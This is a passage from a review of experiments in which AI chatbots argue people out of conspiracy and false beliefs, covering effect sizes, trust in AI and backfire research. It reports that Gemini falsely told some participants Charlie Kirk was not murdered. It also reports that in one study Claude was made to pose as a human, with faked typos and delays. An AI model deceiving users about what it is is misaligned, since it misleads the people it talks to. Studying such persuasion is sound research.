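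The first experiment also checked its measure of belief in two ways. Belief fell by 13.3 points when the rated statement left out the participant's own evidence, which suggests that participants were not just conceding that one piece of evidence was wrong while still believing the theory. It fell by 10.3 points when participants gave their first rating before explaining their evidence, which suggests that explaining it did not inflate that rating.

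The no-facts version was the only one that clearly did worse. The model still told participants that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking them to think of the victims of the 11 September attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Belief fell by 3.8 points, some of which might have happened anyway, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group.

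This is good evidence that facts and argument matter, but it does not completely isolate their effect. The instruction removed specific facts, citations and reasoned rebuttal together, and the model used other appeals in their place. Part of the shortfall could come from those appeals. For example, a believer who wanted to discuss melting steel may have found an appeal to the feelings of the bereaved irritating.

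None of the other versions in the first experiment differed detectably from the baseline, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that length, neutrality and a friendly framing make no difference. For example, the effect was an estimated 1.8 points smaller when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, but the 95% interval runs from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. A reduction of 6.1 points would be more than half of the baseline effect.

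An interval of that width implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 6 points here. Costello and colleagues put the threshold for these comparisons at 6 to 7 points, or 53% to 63% of the baseline effect. If the AI's apparent neutrality accounted for a third of the effect, or 3.6 points, the experiment would probably have missed it.

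The comparisons do rule out that any one of these features accounts for most of the effect. For each version except the one without facts, the researchers estimate a probability of at least 97% that it kept at least half of the baseline effect. The disclosed-intent result is encouraging for an assistant that ought to be honest about what it is doing, since being open about the aim of the conversation seems to reduce the effect by about half at most, and possibly not at all. But the researchers removed the features one at a time. A polite manner might make up for the loss of apparent neutrality, and apparent neutrality for the loss of politeness, in which case removing both would weaken the effect more than either result suggests.

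The comparison with a single message is more precise because it included more people. One message retained an estimated 79% of the effect of the full conversation, with an interval from 58% to 101%. The model wrote that message in reply to the reasons the participant had just given. So the back-and-forth probably adds a little, while most of the effect comes from an answer that fits the person's reasons.

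Participants who said that the arguments they had previously heard against their theory were weak changed their minds less, by about 3.5 points for each standard deviation on that question. This group may include many people who have heard official reassurances and found them unconvincing. Among people who said that most of those close to them shared the belief, the effect was about 7 points. That is smaller than the average, but the experiment did not show a reliable relationship between the size of the effect and how many of the people close to a participant shared the belief. Even so, belief fell at every level of initial conviction, including among the most certain fifth of participants, which is hard to reconcile with the view that committed believers do not respond to evidence.

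### Recent events and old prejudices

If debunking dialogues change beliefs by presenting evidence, they should work less well for events about which little is known. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this after two shootings. They ran the first experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, when investigators had found no manifesto and no clear motive. They ran the second about a week after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when somewhat more was known about the killer. The analyses cover 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all of whom held conspiratorial views of the event.

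Half of the participants had a conversation with Google's Gemini meant to debunk their theory. A quarter talked with it about cats and dogs, and a quarter read a list of 15 facts about the shooting, with citations to news organisations. Compared with the chat about pets, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and by 7.5 after the Kirk assassination. Compared with the list, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so reading the list lowered belief by only about one point more than chatting about pets.

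The effects are roughly half the size of those for older theories, as one would expect if the model had less evidence to offer. In the Trump conversations, the model relied less on facts and more on pointing out how little anyone yet knew, asking questions that prompted reflection, and advising people to consult credible sources. But more information was available about Kirk's killer, and the effect was not noticeably larger. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different versions of Gemini and concerned very different events, but it is a reason to doubt that persuasion rises steadily with the number of facts available.

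In 34 of the conversations after the assassination, Gemini wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding these conversations did not change the immediate results much. But to a person who suspects that AI companies help to hide the truth, such an error would look like strong confirmation. The risk is greatest just after an event, when conspiracy theories spread fastest.

Both experiments also measured participants' trust in the official explanation of the shooting. After the Trump shooting, the debunking dialogue had no detectable effect on that trust, which the researchers suggest was because there was no clear official explanation to trust yet. After the Kirk assassination, trust in the official explanation rose by 5.1 points more than in the group that discussed pets, but not detectably more than in the group that read the list. People can thus become less sure of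 a cover-up without thinking any better of the officials they suspected of it. This would be expected if a debunking dialogue weakens belief in a particular theory but leaves a person's general view of the authorities mostly unchanged.

Dropout was a bigger problem here than in the other experiments. In the Trump study, 32 people in the debunking dialogue left before finishing the survey, compared with 3 in the conversation about pets and none in the group reading the list. The researchers counted everyone who left as unchanged. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about who left, the dialogue's advantage over the list becomes uncertain in the Trump study but remains in the Kirk study.

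Antisemitic conspiracy theories are centuries old and bound up with prejudice, so a believer may hold on to them for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a January 2025 experiment that recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories, for example that Jewish families such as the Rothschilds manipulate world events. The experiment used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was supported by the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism.

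One group discussed their theory with Claude. Two others discussed working from home, and one of these then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The message made the purpose of the experiment obvious without offering any evidence, so this third group was a test of whether participants lower their ratings merely to please the researchers. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat alone and by 9.3 points more than the chat followed by the message. So knowing what the researchers wanted, or learning that their belief had been labelled a dangerous conspiracy theory, may account for some of the change but not most of it.

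The effect was again smaller among participants who believed the antisemitic theories most strongly overall, and among those with the least favourable view of Jews. Average feelings towards Jews did not change, but among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view, ratings of Jews rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group.

Rabb and colleagues contacted participants again about five weeks later, and 896 replied. Among those who had discussed their theory, average belief had fallen from 82 to 67 and then risen only to 70, so about 80% of the drop remained. But belief in the control group had also drifted down, which narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers prefer to measure how well each person's immediate change predicts their change a month later, and by that measure 49% of the effect persisted. By the same measure, 53% of the effect on feelings towards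 Jews persisted among people who had started out unfavourable.

In this line of research, the belief closest to plain institutional distrust is that officials stole the 2020 presidential election. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested debunking dialogues with an AI model on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. The dialogues reduced belief more than an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the theory was wrong. Tailoring the arguments to participants' information or values made no significant difference. The strongest deniers changed most, although they also had the most room to change. Someone who thinks that election officials in several states conspired must distrust many institutions, so this population is more relevant here than people who believe theories about aliens. However, the experiments selected people for their belief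 about the election, and some may have doubted that one election while trusting the police, their doctor and the local newspaper.

### Replications, vaccines and climate change

At least one of Costello, Pennycook and Rand took part in each of these experiments. The effect has appeared with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the experiments share a procedure and similar pools of paid volunteers, so a weakness in either would affect all the results. The most direct outside support comes from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the 2024 results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

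The parent's belief about autism concerns a medical risk to a child and need not involve a conspiracy, unlike most of the theories in these experiments. The closest result in the 2024 experiments is the 12-point fall in belief in theories about COVID-19, which are quite different from a worry about the measles vaccine. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* extends the finding to health more broadly, but it also studies conspiracy beliefs.

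Other researchers have studied vaccines and climate change directly. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and colleagues (2023) in which information from a chatbot improved people's attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines and their intentions to get one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) lists scepticism about vaccines and climate change among the attitudes that conversations with language models have been able to address.

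For the parent, a chatbot should be compared with what they would otherwise have read, such as a clinic's leaflet or web page. A chat about cats is a fair control for testing whether the conversation has any effect, but if a chatbot does no better than a good leaflet, there is little reason to prefer it. Among the conspiracy studies, the closest equivalent to a leaflet is the fact lists in the two shooting experiments, and the dialogue clearly beat them. But those lists described events about which little was known, and they did not answer the reader's particular theory. Researchers know far more about the measles vaccine, and a leaflet can anticipate the most common worries. A trial for parents would also have to record whether the child got the vaccine, because a 13-point fall on a belief scale does not show that.

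Research on climate change suggests that AI assistants may be less convincing to people who don't already accept the scientific consensus. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. Participants who already accepted the consensus found its answers more credible, as did younger people and those who had used ChatGPT before. These differences mattered more than how ChatGPT wrote its answers. Wang measured credibility, and people can change their minds a little after reading an answer they find only partly credible. Still, Levy's account predicts this pattern, because it holds that people judge a source partly by whether it agrees with what they already accept.

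### Who takes part

The people in these experiments had signed up to take surveys for money. *Just the Facts* reports that they enrolled without knowing that the study concerned conspiracy beliefs, and that few left when they found out, so the samples do not consist of people who wanted someone to change their minds. But participants still had to be willing to join an academic study. In the 2024 experiments, they began by accepting a consent form from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which told them that other researchers might receive their data with identifying details removed. A person who thinks that universities are corrupt might well have declined to take part.

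The analysis of the second experiment in *Just the Facts* covers 903 of the 2,082 people who began it. The researchers excluded 483 for using a mobile phone, although many people presumably consult an assistant on one. They also excluded people who failed attention checks and those who said that the model had summarised their belief inaccurately. These exclusions make sense for measuring an effect cleanly, but they leave a group of attentive people who are willing to write at length. In that group, 57% had a university degree, compared with about 36% of American adults aged 25 and over.

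The researchers have also put their model on a public website, DebunkBot, which gives some idea of who uses it without being paid. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) covers the site's first few months. The site had more than 30,000 visitors after heavy press coverage, but most did not complete a conversation. Those who did were 89% white, 68% Democratic and 11.5% Republican, and more of them had a doctorate than had only finished high school. About a third of users refused to let researchers use their data, and Dollman remarks that people suspicious enough to refuse are the ones researchers would most like to study. Some 61% of participants ended less certain of their theory, but there was no control group, so it is unclear how much of that change the conversations caused.

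The site's name and its invitation to "Test your beliefs against an AI" may have put some people off. Dollman thinks the wording is slightly combative, and that visitors may see a contest they win by not changing their minds. A different design might attract different people, but Costello and colleagues themselves considered it "quite unlikely that all, or even many, entrenched believers" would choose to talk to such a chatbot. Rabb and colleagues add that believers may see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy.

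The effect on a population depends on how much the conversation changes participants' beliefs and how many people have it. Suppose a debunking dialogue lowers belief in the autism claim by 13 points among parents who complete one, but only one distrustful parent in twenty would agree to do so. Average belief among distrustful parents would then fall by 0.65 points. Doubling the number who take part would help as much as doubling the persuasive effect, and would probably be easier.

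### What the experiments reveal about institutional distrust

Several of these studies asked participants how much they trusted institutions. In the second of the 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues used five questions adapted from the OECD's guidelines on measuring trust. People with more institutional trust changed their minds more, and in one analysis this was the most important of the characteristics compared. Trust in AI also mattered. Belief still fell in every subgroup in that analysis, by between 7 and 21 points.

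Taken at face value, this is what Goldenberg and Levy would expect: people who distrust institutions can still change their minds, but by less. But participants answered the questions about trust after the conversation. Suppose two people start with equally low trust in the government, and the model convinces only one of them that officials did not stage the 11 September attacks. That person may then report more trust than the other. An analyst would find that people with more trust had changed their minds more, even though initial trust made no difference.

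The study of antisemitic theories had the same timing, so Rabb and colleagues decided not to test institutional trust as a moderator. In the Kirk experiment, the questions about institutions also came at the end. The 2024 finding is therefore a plausible hint that distrustful people respond less, but it can't show how much less. To find out, researchers would only need to ask the same questions at the start of the survey and recruit enough people who strongly distrust institutions.

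### Assistants that have no instructions to persuade

Few distrustful people may visit a debunking website, but many already use ordinary assistants, and they can ask them questions without seeking correction. However, no researcher is instructing an ordinary assistant to change the user's mind. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such an instruction by randomly assigning American voters to discuss a policy issue with a language model. On average, voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, but the entire shift came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Without that instruction, they detected no effect, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect they had defined in advance as meaningful.

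That seems to conflict with the inform-only version in *Just the Facts*, which lowered belief as much as the persuasive version did. But the voters were discussing policies, on which reasonable people disagree and a model may well describe several points of view, while the conspiracy believers were discussing factual claims with a great deal of evidence against them. The inform-only model was also instructed to provide facts and counterarguments about the participant's theory, so it was less neutral than its name suggests. An assistant answering a parent's question about vaccines and autism falls somewhere between the two, because it has no instruction to persuade but an accurate answer contradicts the parent's belief.

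Much may depend on what the parent types. In the experiments, the model had each person's reasons before it replied, because people had given them in the survey. A parent who asks only whether vaccines cause autism will probably get a general answer, and judging by the lists of facts about the two shootings, such answers change belief very little. A parent who mentions the nephew gives the assistant something specific to address. An assistant could also draw out the parent's reasons by asking what prompted the question before answering it.

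## Does it matter that the speaker is an AI?

Costello and colleagues expect a person with the same facts to persuade about as well as an assistant. Researchers who study source credibility expect the speaker to matter more, but they rely on decades of experiments with human speakers, and those results may or may not apply to machines.

### What makes a human speaker believable

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had students at Yale University read articles on open questions of the day, such as whether anyone could soon build an atomic submarine. Some students read an article attributed to the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others read the same text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Students moved towards an article's conclusion roughly three times as often when they considered its source credible. Both groups learned about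 the same amount, so those given the *Pravda* version had evidently paid attention but not believed it.

A speaker's honesty seems to matter more than their expertise when they are correcting a claim. Guillory and Geraci (2013) had people read a story suggesting that a politician had taken a bribe, followed by a retraction. People relied less on the bribe claim if the retraction came from someone they saw as trustworthy, but the speaker's expertise made little difference. Ecker and Antonio (2021) found the same pattern in two further experiments, in which retractions from untrustworthy speakers had no effect.

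An assistant's most obvious strength is how much it knows. If these results apply to AI, it would do little good to tell the parent with the vaccine appointment that the assistant passes medical exams, because the parent never thought health agencies knew too little medicine. The parent would need some reason to think the assistant isn't slanting its answer.

A speaker can give such a reason by saying something against their own interest. The political scientist Adam Berinsky (2017) tested corrections of the rumour that the 2010 US health care reform would create "death panels" to decide which elderly patients deserved treatment. A denial from a Republican, whose party opposed the reform, made people more likely to reject the rumour, regardless of their own politics. A Democrat's denial was weaker evidence because a Democrat would probably have denied the rumour even if it were true. An assistant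 has no party to speak against, but it can quote people who have spoken against their own side. It could tell the parent that even the health secretary's research had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026.

### Does distrust of institutions extend to AI?

People who distrust institutions might also distrust AI assistants, or they might turn to assistants as an alternative. Two widely quoted surveys seem to give opposite results.

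The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public opinion on AI, runs online discussions called Global Dialogues with about 1,000 people at a time. In one round, 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. But a survey by the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis found very little trust in chatbots (Shin, 2026, *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*).

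| | Global Dialogues (Tech and Social Cohesion) | Weidenbaum Center (Shin) |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 1,052 people in 68 countries who joined an online discussion | 2,954 people, a nationally representative American sample |
| What they might trust a chatbot to do | Act in their best interests | Give them political information |
| Trust in chatbots | 58% | 12% |
| Trust in the alternative | 28% (elected officials) | 37% (traditional media) |

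The questions explain part of the difference, because the surveys asked about trust to do different things (O'Neill's "To do what?"). Someone who uses a chatbot to write job applications may well think it serves their interests and still not believe what it tells them about an election. Shin also used a strict threshold, counting only people who trust chatbots "most of the time" or "just about always". A looser threshold would not have closed the gap, because more than half of the respondents said they "almost never" trust chatbots for political information.

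The samples differ as well. People who agree to discuss AI on an online platform are probably more comfortable with it than average. The American sample included many people with little experience of chatbots, and only about two in ten had got political information from one in the past week. One survey also makes chatbots look better by comparing them with politicians, whom few people trust. In its full ranking, the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* places family doctors and public research institutions above chatbots. So even in the survey most favourable to AI, participants as a group had not lost trust in established expertise. The two surveys differ in so many ways that no one can say how much each difference affects the results.

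People repeating the 58% figure have also changed its meaning. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* says that 58% of people trust chatbots *more than* their elected representatives, which is different from saying that 58% trust chatbots. If 58% trust chatbots and 28% trust officials, the share who trust chatbots but not officials could be anywhere from 30% to 58% of everyone, or about 42% to 81% of the people who do not trust officials. Within that second range, a figure above 58% would suggest that people who distrust officials are more likely than others to trust chatbots, and a figure below 58% would suggest that they are less likely to. The two percentages are not enough to determine which is true, but the project has published its data, so a researcher could check.

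Shin's results by party are more informative. Only about one in four Republicans trust traditional media, compared with more than half of Democrats, but about one in ten people in each party trust chatbots. Use is also similar, with 22% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats having got political information from a chatbot in the past week. Distrust of the media may make some people distrust chatbots and drive others to them, with the two effects cancelling out, but neither seems to dominate. In both of its experiments, Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts* found no significant difference in trust in AI between people who named a conspiracy theory they believed and people who did not.

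Many people may turn to assistants for reasons that have little to do with distrust. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that most people who asked a chatbot about their health wanted quick advice, and that trouble affording or getting care also played a part, particularly for younger adults. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports that nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health finds the information helpful. But most people who found it unhelpful would have stopped using chatbots for this, and a person can find a wrong answer helpful.

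### Trust in the companies

People trust the companies behind chatbots much less than the chatbots themselves. Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, reports that 56.6% of participants trust AI chatbots and 15.5% distrust them, while 34.6% trust AI companies and 36.9% distrust them. The questions' wording may explain some of this gap. The project asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests, but asked whether companies "do what is right". A person could think a company treats its workers or competitors badly but still makes a product that serves its users.

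American polling also shows little faith in the industry. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* describes a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In it, 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it effectively. Nearly half of respondents used chatbots.

Manzini and colleagues would find this combination unstable, because they think anyone who trusts an assistant is also trusting the company that controls it. Many users may not think about the company while typing a question. If so, their trust could fall quickly once somebody reminds them who owns the assistant.

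### When people think they are talking to a human

Experiments can test more directly whether the speaker matters, by keeping the AI's arguments the same and changing who people think is making them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants they would talk to an AI and others they would talk to an "expert". Everyone talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers also gave the model a more human-like tone in half of the conversations. Of the 955 people in the analysis, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory and 449 discussed some other belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

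Neither the label nor the tone made a detectable difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5. The effect on the parent may be closer to the smaller figure, because believing that vaccines cause autism need not involve a conspiracy. The experiment also had no control group, and ratings in other experiments have fallen by a point or two without any counterargument, so the true effect on the other claims may be smaller still.

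Boissin and colleagues calculated that their data favoured, by about 518,000 to 1, a model in which label and tone have no effect. The ratio is so large partly because the rival model contained six extra terms, for the label, the tone and their combinations, and each unnecessary term counts against a model. If all six contributed equally, the ratio would be about 9 to 1 for each, which is good but not overwhelming evidence.

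Another reason for caution is that only 45% of people in the "expert" group later wrote something showing that they had taken the speaker for a human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the "expert" group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), although the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left would have changed their mind. The "expert" label also suggests both a human and a person with credentials, which could have opposite effects on somebody who dislikes experts. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the study does not show that source effects never matter, and that her team planned to test an AI presented as hostile or untrustworthy.

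A later experiment did find a difference, and its participants were more like the parent. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up this pretence, the researchers added typing delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. The model rewrote its messages to both groups in a human-like style, so the messages should not have differed systematically.

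Belief fell by 7.9 points more under the AI label, and by 13.8 points more under the human label, than in a control group that chatted about the fire service. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better because people would be less defensive with a machine, but participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. The difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the human label's advantage. The kind of human participants imagined did not matter, so even a supposed journalist did better than an AI.

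However, Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. Those people may have been more sceptical in general and harder to persuade, and the AI group lost nobody for this reason. Among the roughly 180 people who remained in the human-label group, belief fell by 13 points on average. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would bring that average down to just under 9 points, compared with 7 under the AI label. That assumption is pessimistic, because the excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief. Still, the apparent advantage of a human speaker depends a good deal on counting only people who accepted the deception.

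Ballot and colleagues offer two explanations for why their result differs from Boissin's. People may care more about the source when their own health is at stake, and opinion of AI may have worsened between the two studies. The choice of human could also matter. An "expert" seems to represent an institution in a way that a student or trainee does not, which might matter to people who dislike official advice on vaccines. Neither experiment supports the idea that debunking dialogues work *because* the speaker is a machine. Among vaccine sceptics, being an AI looks more like a disadvantage, though belief still fell substantially.

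### People who already distrust AI

Another approach is to ask people how much they trust AI and see whether those with little trust change their minds less. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 participants, who rated the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Participants gave this rating before the conversation, so the analysis avoids the timing problem that affects the 2024 result on institutional trust.

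For each step up the scale of trust in AI, the conversation lowered belief by a further 2.13 points (95% interval 1.09 to 3.16). Among people one standard deviation below average in trust, it still lowered belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated chat did. Costello and colleagues conclude that trust in AI may help a little but is not necessary. Two of the three experiments are the 2024 ones, whose public dataset contained errors, but the relationship did not differ detectably between the three.

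Trust matters more than "a little" suggests. Over the six steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the effect changes by nearly 13 points, about as much as the average effect of the conversation in the most recent experiment. The 10.7-point figure describes people with fairly low trust, not the most distrustful. If one standard deviation below average corresponds to a 3 on the scale, a straight line would put the effect for people who answered 1 at about 6 points, which is still a real effect but roughly half the usual one.

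Trust in AI was not randomly assigned, so people with low trust may have differed in other ways that made them harder to persuade. Participants' own explanations give some support to both sides. In the experiment that asked for explanations, people who changed their minds overwhelmingly credited the facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. People who did not change their minds complained of too little depth and evidence, but some also said that the AI was untrustworthy or not objective.

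### A warning that the AI is biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison changed people's opinion of the AI instead of just measuring it. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They chose the six so that the errors would not all be common to one party. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

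Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, without being told in which direction. A third quarter read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favour the party they opposed. Republicans were told these were mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, and Democrats were told they were cable news, X and conservative websites. The last quarter read the same warning and also learned about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. They saw a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi, whichever they were likely to dislike. All of this information was true, and Altman's record was mixed enough to support both versions.

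| What participants read first | Average fall in agreement with the false belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| The AI may be biased, in no particular direction | about 1.17 | about 2% |
| The AI learned from the other party's sources | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's political ties | 0.86 | 28% |

The general warning had almost no effect, but both partisan warnings clearly weakened persuasion. The 95% interval for the strongest warning is 16% to 40%. Among people who had strongly held the false belief, 34% of those who read no warning gave it up entirely, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest one. The sentences about training data seem to have caused most of the reduction in persuasion, because the details about Altman added only a few percentage points.

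The warning may have reduced the effect by somewhat more than 28%. Every group discussed its false belief with ChatGPT, so the experiment did not measure how far agreement would have fallen without that conversation. If agreement would have fallen by 0.2 of the 1.20 points anyway, the warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00, or 34%, which still leaves most of the effect.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also used an AI model to compare the transcripts, to see whether people who had read the strongest warning stopped listening or argued back. These people argued back, writing more than the others and disputing more of what ChatGPT told them, and showed little sign of disengaging or simply dismissing it. They resembled the students who read *Pravda* carefully and did not believe it.

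The researchers compare their result with earlier work on political persuasion. Some studies found that information about a policy persuades people just as much when they learn that their own party's leaders disagree with it. But in an experiment by Kim (2025), reminding people of their party loyalty and then presenting evidence about health care reform rudely halved the evidence's effect, from 6 percentage points to 3. The warning about ChatGPT also weakened persuasion, but by less than in Kim's experiment.

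### Doubting an assistant and suspecting it

These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate a low opinion of AI in general from a suspicion that a particular assistant is working against people like oneself. People with a low opinion of AI may think that chatbots make things up or that the technology is overrated, but many of them still changed their minds when they heard good evidence. A warning that AI can be biased in some unspecified way gives people a reason for this sort of doubt, and it had almost no effect. The partisan warning, which suggested that ChatGPT favoured the other side, had a much larger effect. It lowered persuasion by 0.22 standard deviations but general trust in AI by only 0.10, so most of the lost persuasion probably did not come from a lower opinion of AI as a whole. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no evidence that the warning's effect depended on people's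 prior trust in AI.

Ballot's result fits this explanation if vaccine sceptics already suspected that an AI would take the official side. The explanation also fits the earlier finding that belief fell almost as much when people knew the AI would try to change their minds, since someone can want to persuade you without being your opponent. The distinction resembles the one between expertise and honesty in the research on human speakers. But no experiment has yet measured both attitudes in the same people and varied each separately, so the explanation is a plausible reading of several studies that none of them has shown on its own.

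Suspicion should do more harm than doubt, even to someone who reasons perfectly. The parent from earlier is 80% sure that the vaccine causes autism, and thinks a large study has a 90% chance of finding no link if the vaccine is harmless and a 9% chance if it isn't. Suppose the assistant reports that three independent studies each found no link.

- A *doubtful* parent thinks that the assistant gets one study in five wrong, at random. After the first study, this parent is 58% sure that the vaccine causes autism. After all three, the figure is 14%, because the assistant is unlikely to have made the same mistake three times.
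- A *suspicious* parent thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the assistant would report "no link" for every study, whatever the studies found. After the first study, this parent is 54% sure. After all three, the figure is still 51%, because a biased assistant would have reported all three in the same way.

The two parents respond similarly to a single claim, but the doubtful parent keeps learning from further claims while the suspicious parent almost stops. Listing more studies is therefore the wrong way for an assistant to respond to suspicion.

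This calculation treats everything the assistant offers as testimony, though some of it can be argument. People mostly have to take the speaker's word for a retraction, whereas a conversation about tax cuts includes arguments they can judge for themselves. That difference may explain why suspicion eliminated the effect of retractions in Ecker and Antonio's experiments but reduced ChatGPT's effect by only about a quarter. In the parent's case, the assistant could point out that autism often becomes noticeable at about the age when children receive the measles vaccine, so some children would show the first signs soon after an injection even if the vaccine played no part. The parent can follow that reasoning without trusting the assistant's motives.

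Checking a source helps even more. If the suspicious parent opens one of the three studies and confirms that it found no link, the estimate falls from 51% to about 9%, because the parent no longer depends on the assistant for that result. But this works only if the parent trusts the researchers who ran the study.

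## Do corrections backfire?

The suspicious parent learned almost nothing from the second and third studies, but did not become surer that the vaccine causes autism. A backfire effect would be worse, because the correction would strengthen the false belief. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* that people often cite this danger as a reason not to correct misinformation. If the danger is real, an assistant might do better not to contradict committed believers.

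### The experiments behind the worry

In *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), American undergraduates read mock news articles about politics. In the first experiment, in autumn 2005, 130 students read about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students' articles also included a correction, which described a CIA report that Iraq had no stockpiles of illicit weapons, and no programme to make them, when US forces invaded. The students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had such weapons but hid or destroyed them just before the invasion. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read no correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who read one. Among everyone else, the correction seemed to work, as 22% agreed without it and 13% agreed with it.

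Nyhan and Reifler explained this by motivated reasoning. People who argue hard enough against an unwelcome correction may end up with more reasons for their belief than they started with. This was an inference, since the experiment did not record what the students were thinking.

They also did not think conservatives were simply distrusting the press, because a reader who distrusts an article should ignore the correction and answer like someone who never saw it. In a second round in spring 2006, they attributed the articles to either the *New York Times* or Fox News, and the source made no detectable difference. But they changed only the name at the top of the page, which students may hardly have noticed.

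The second round, with 197 students, gave mixed results. Correcting the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue backfired among conservatives, whose agreement with the claim rose from 36% to 67%. Correcting the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research made no significant difference among liberals, the group expected to believe it. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment with a simpler question, the correction worked on conservatives. They then looked for a group that still resisted the correction and found one among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, but only eight right-of-centre students had given that answer.

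These samples are very small for such a famous result. The first experiment had 33 conservatives in total, so the gap between 32% and 64% would have disappeared if about four of them had answered differently.

### Larger experiments

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tested corrections of claims on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues, where backfire seemed most likely, but none of the corrections backfired.

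Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, also looked for backlash under conditions that favoured it. They ran their first experiment on a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, about ten days after what was then the largest mass shooting in American history. Participants saw graphs, supposedly from an academic article, suggesting either that gun control reduces gun deaths and assaults or that it doesn't. Neither supporters nor opponents of gun control shifted their views away from the evidence they saw.

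A later experiment returned to the death penalty, the subject of a well-known 1979 study in which students on both sides said they had become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects some of the later experiment's published figures. Its estimates imply that replacing two items of evidence against the death penalty with two in favour would move supporters 0.68 scale points towards it and opponents 0.23. The estimates for opponents were too uncertain to distinguish from no effect, so opponents may have ignored the evidence, but there is no sign that they reacted against it.

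### How unreliable answers can look like backfire

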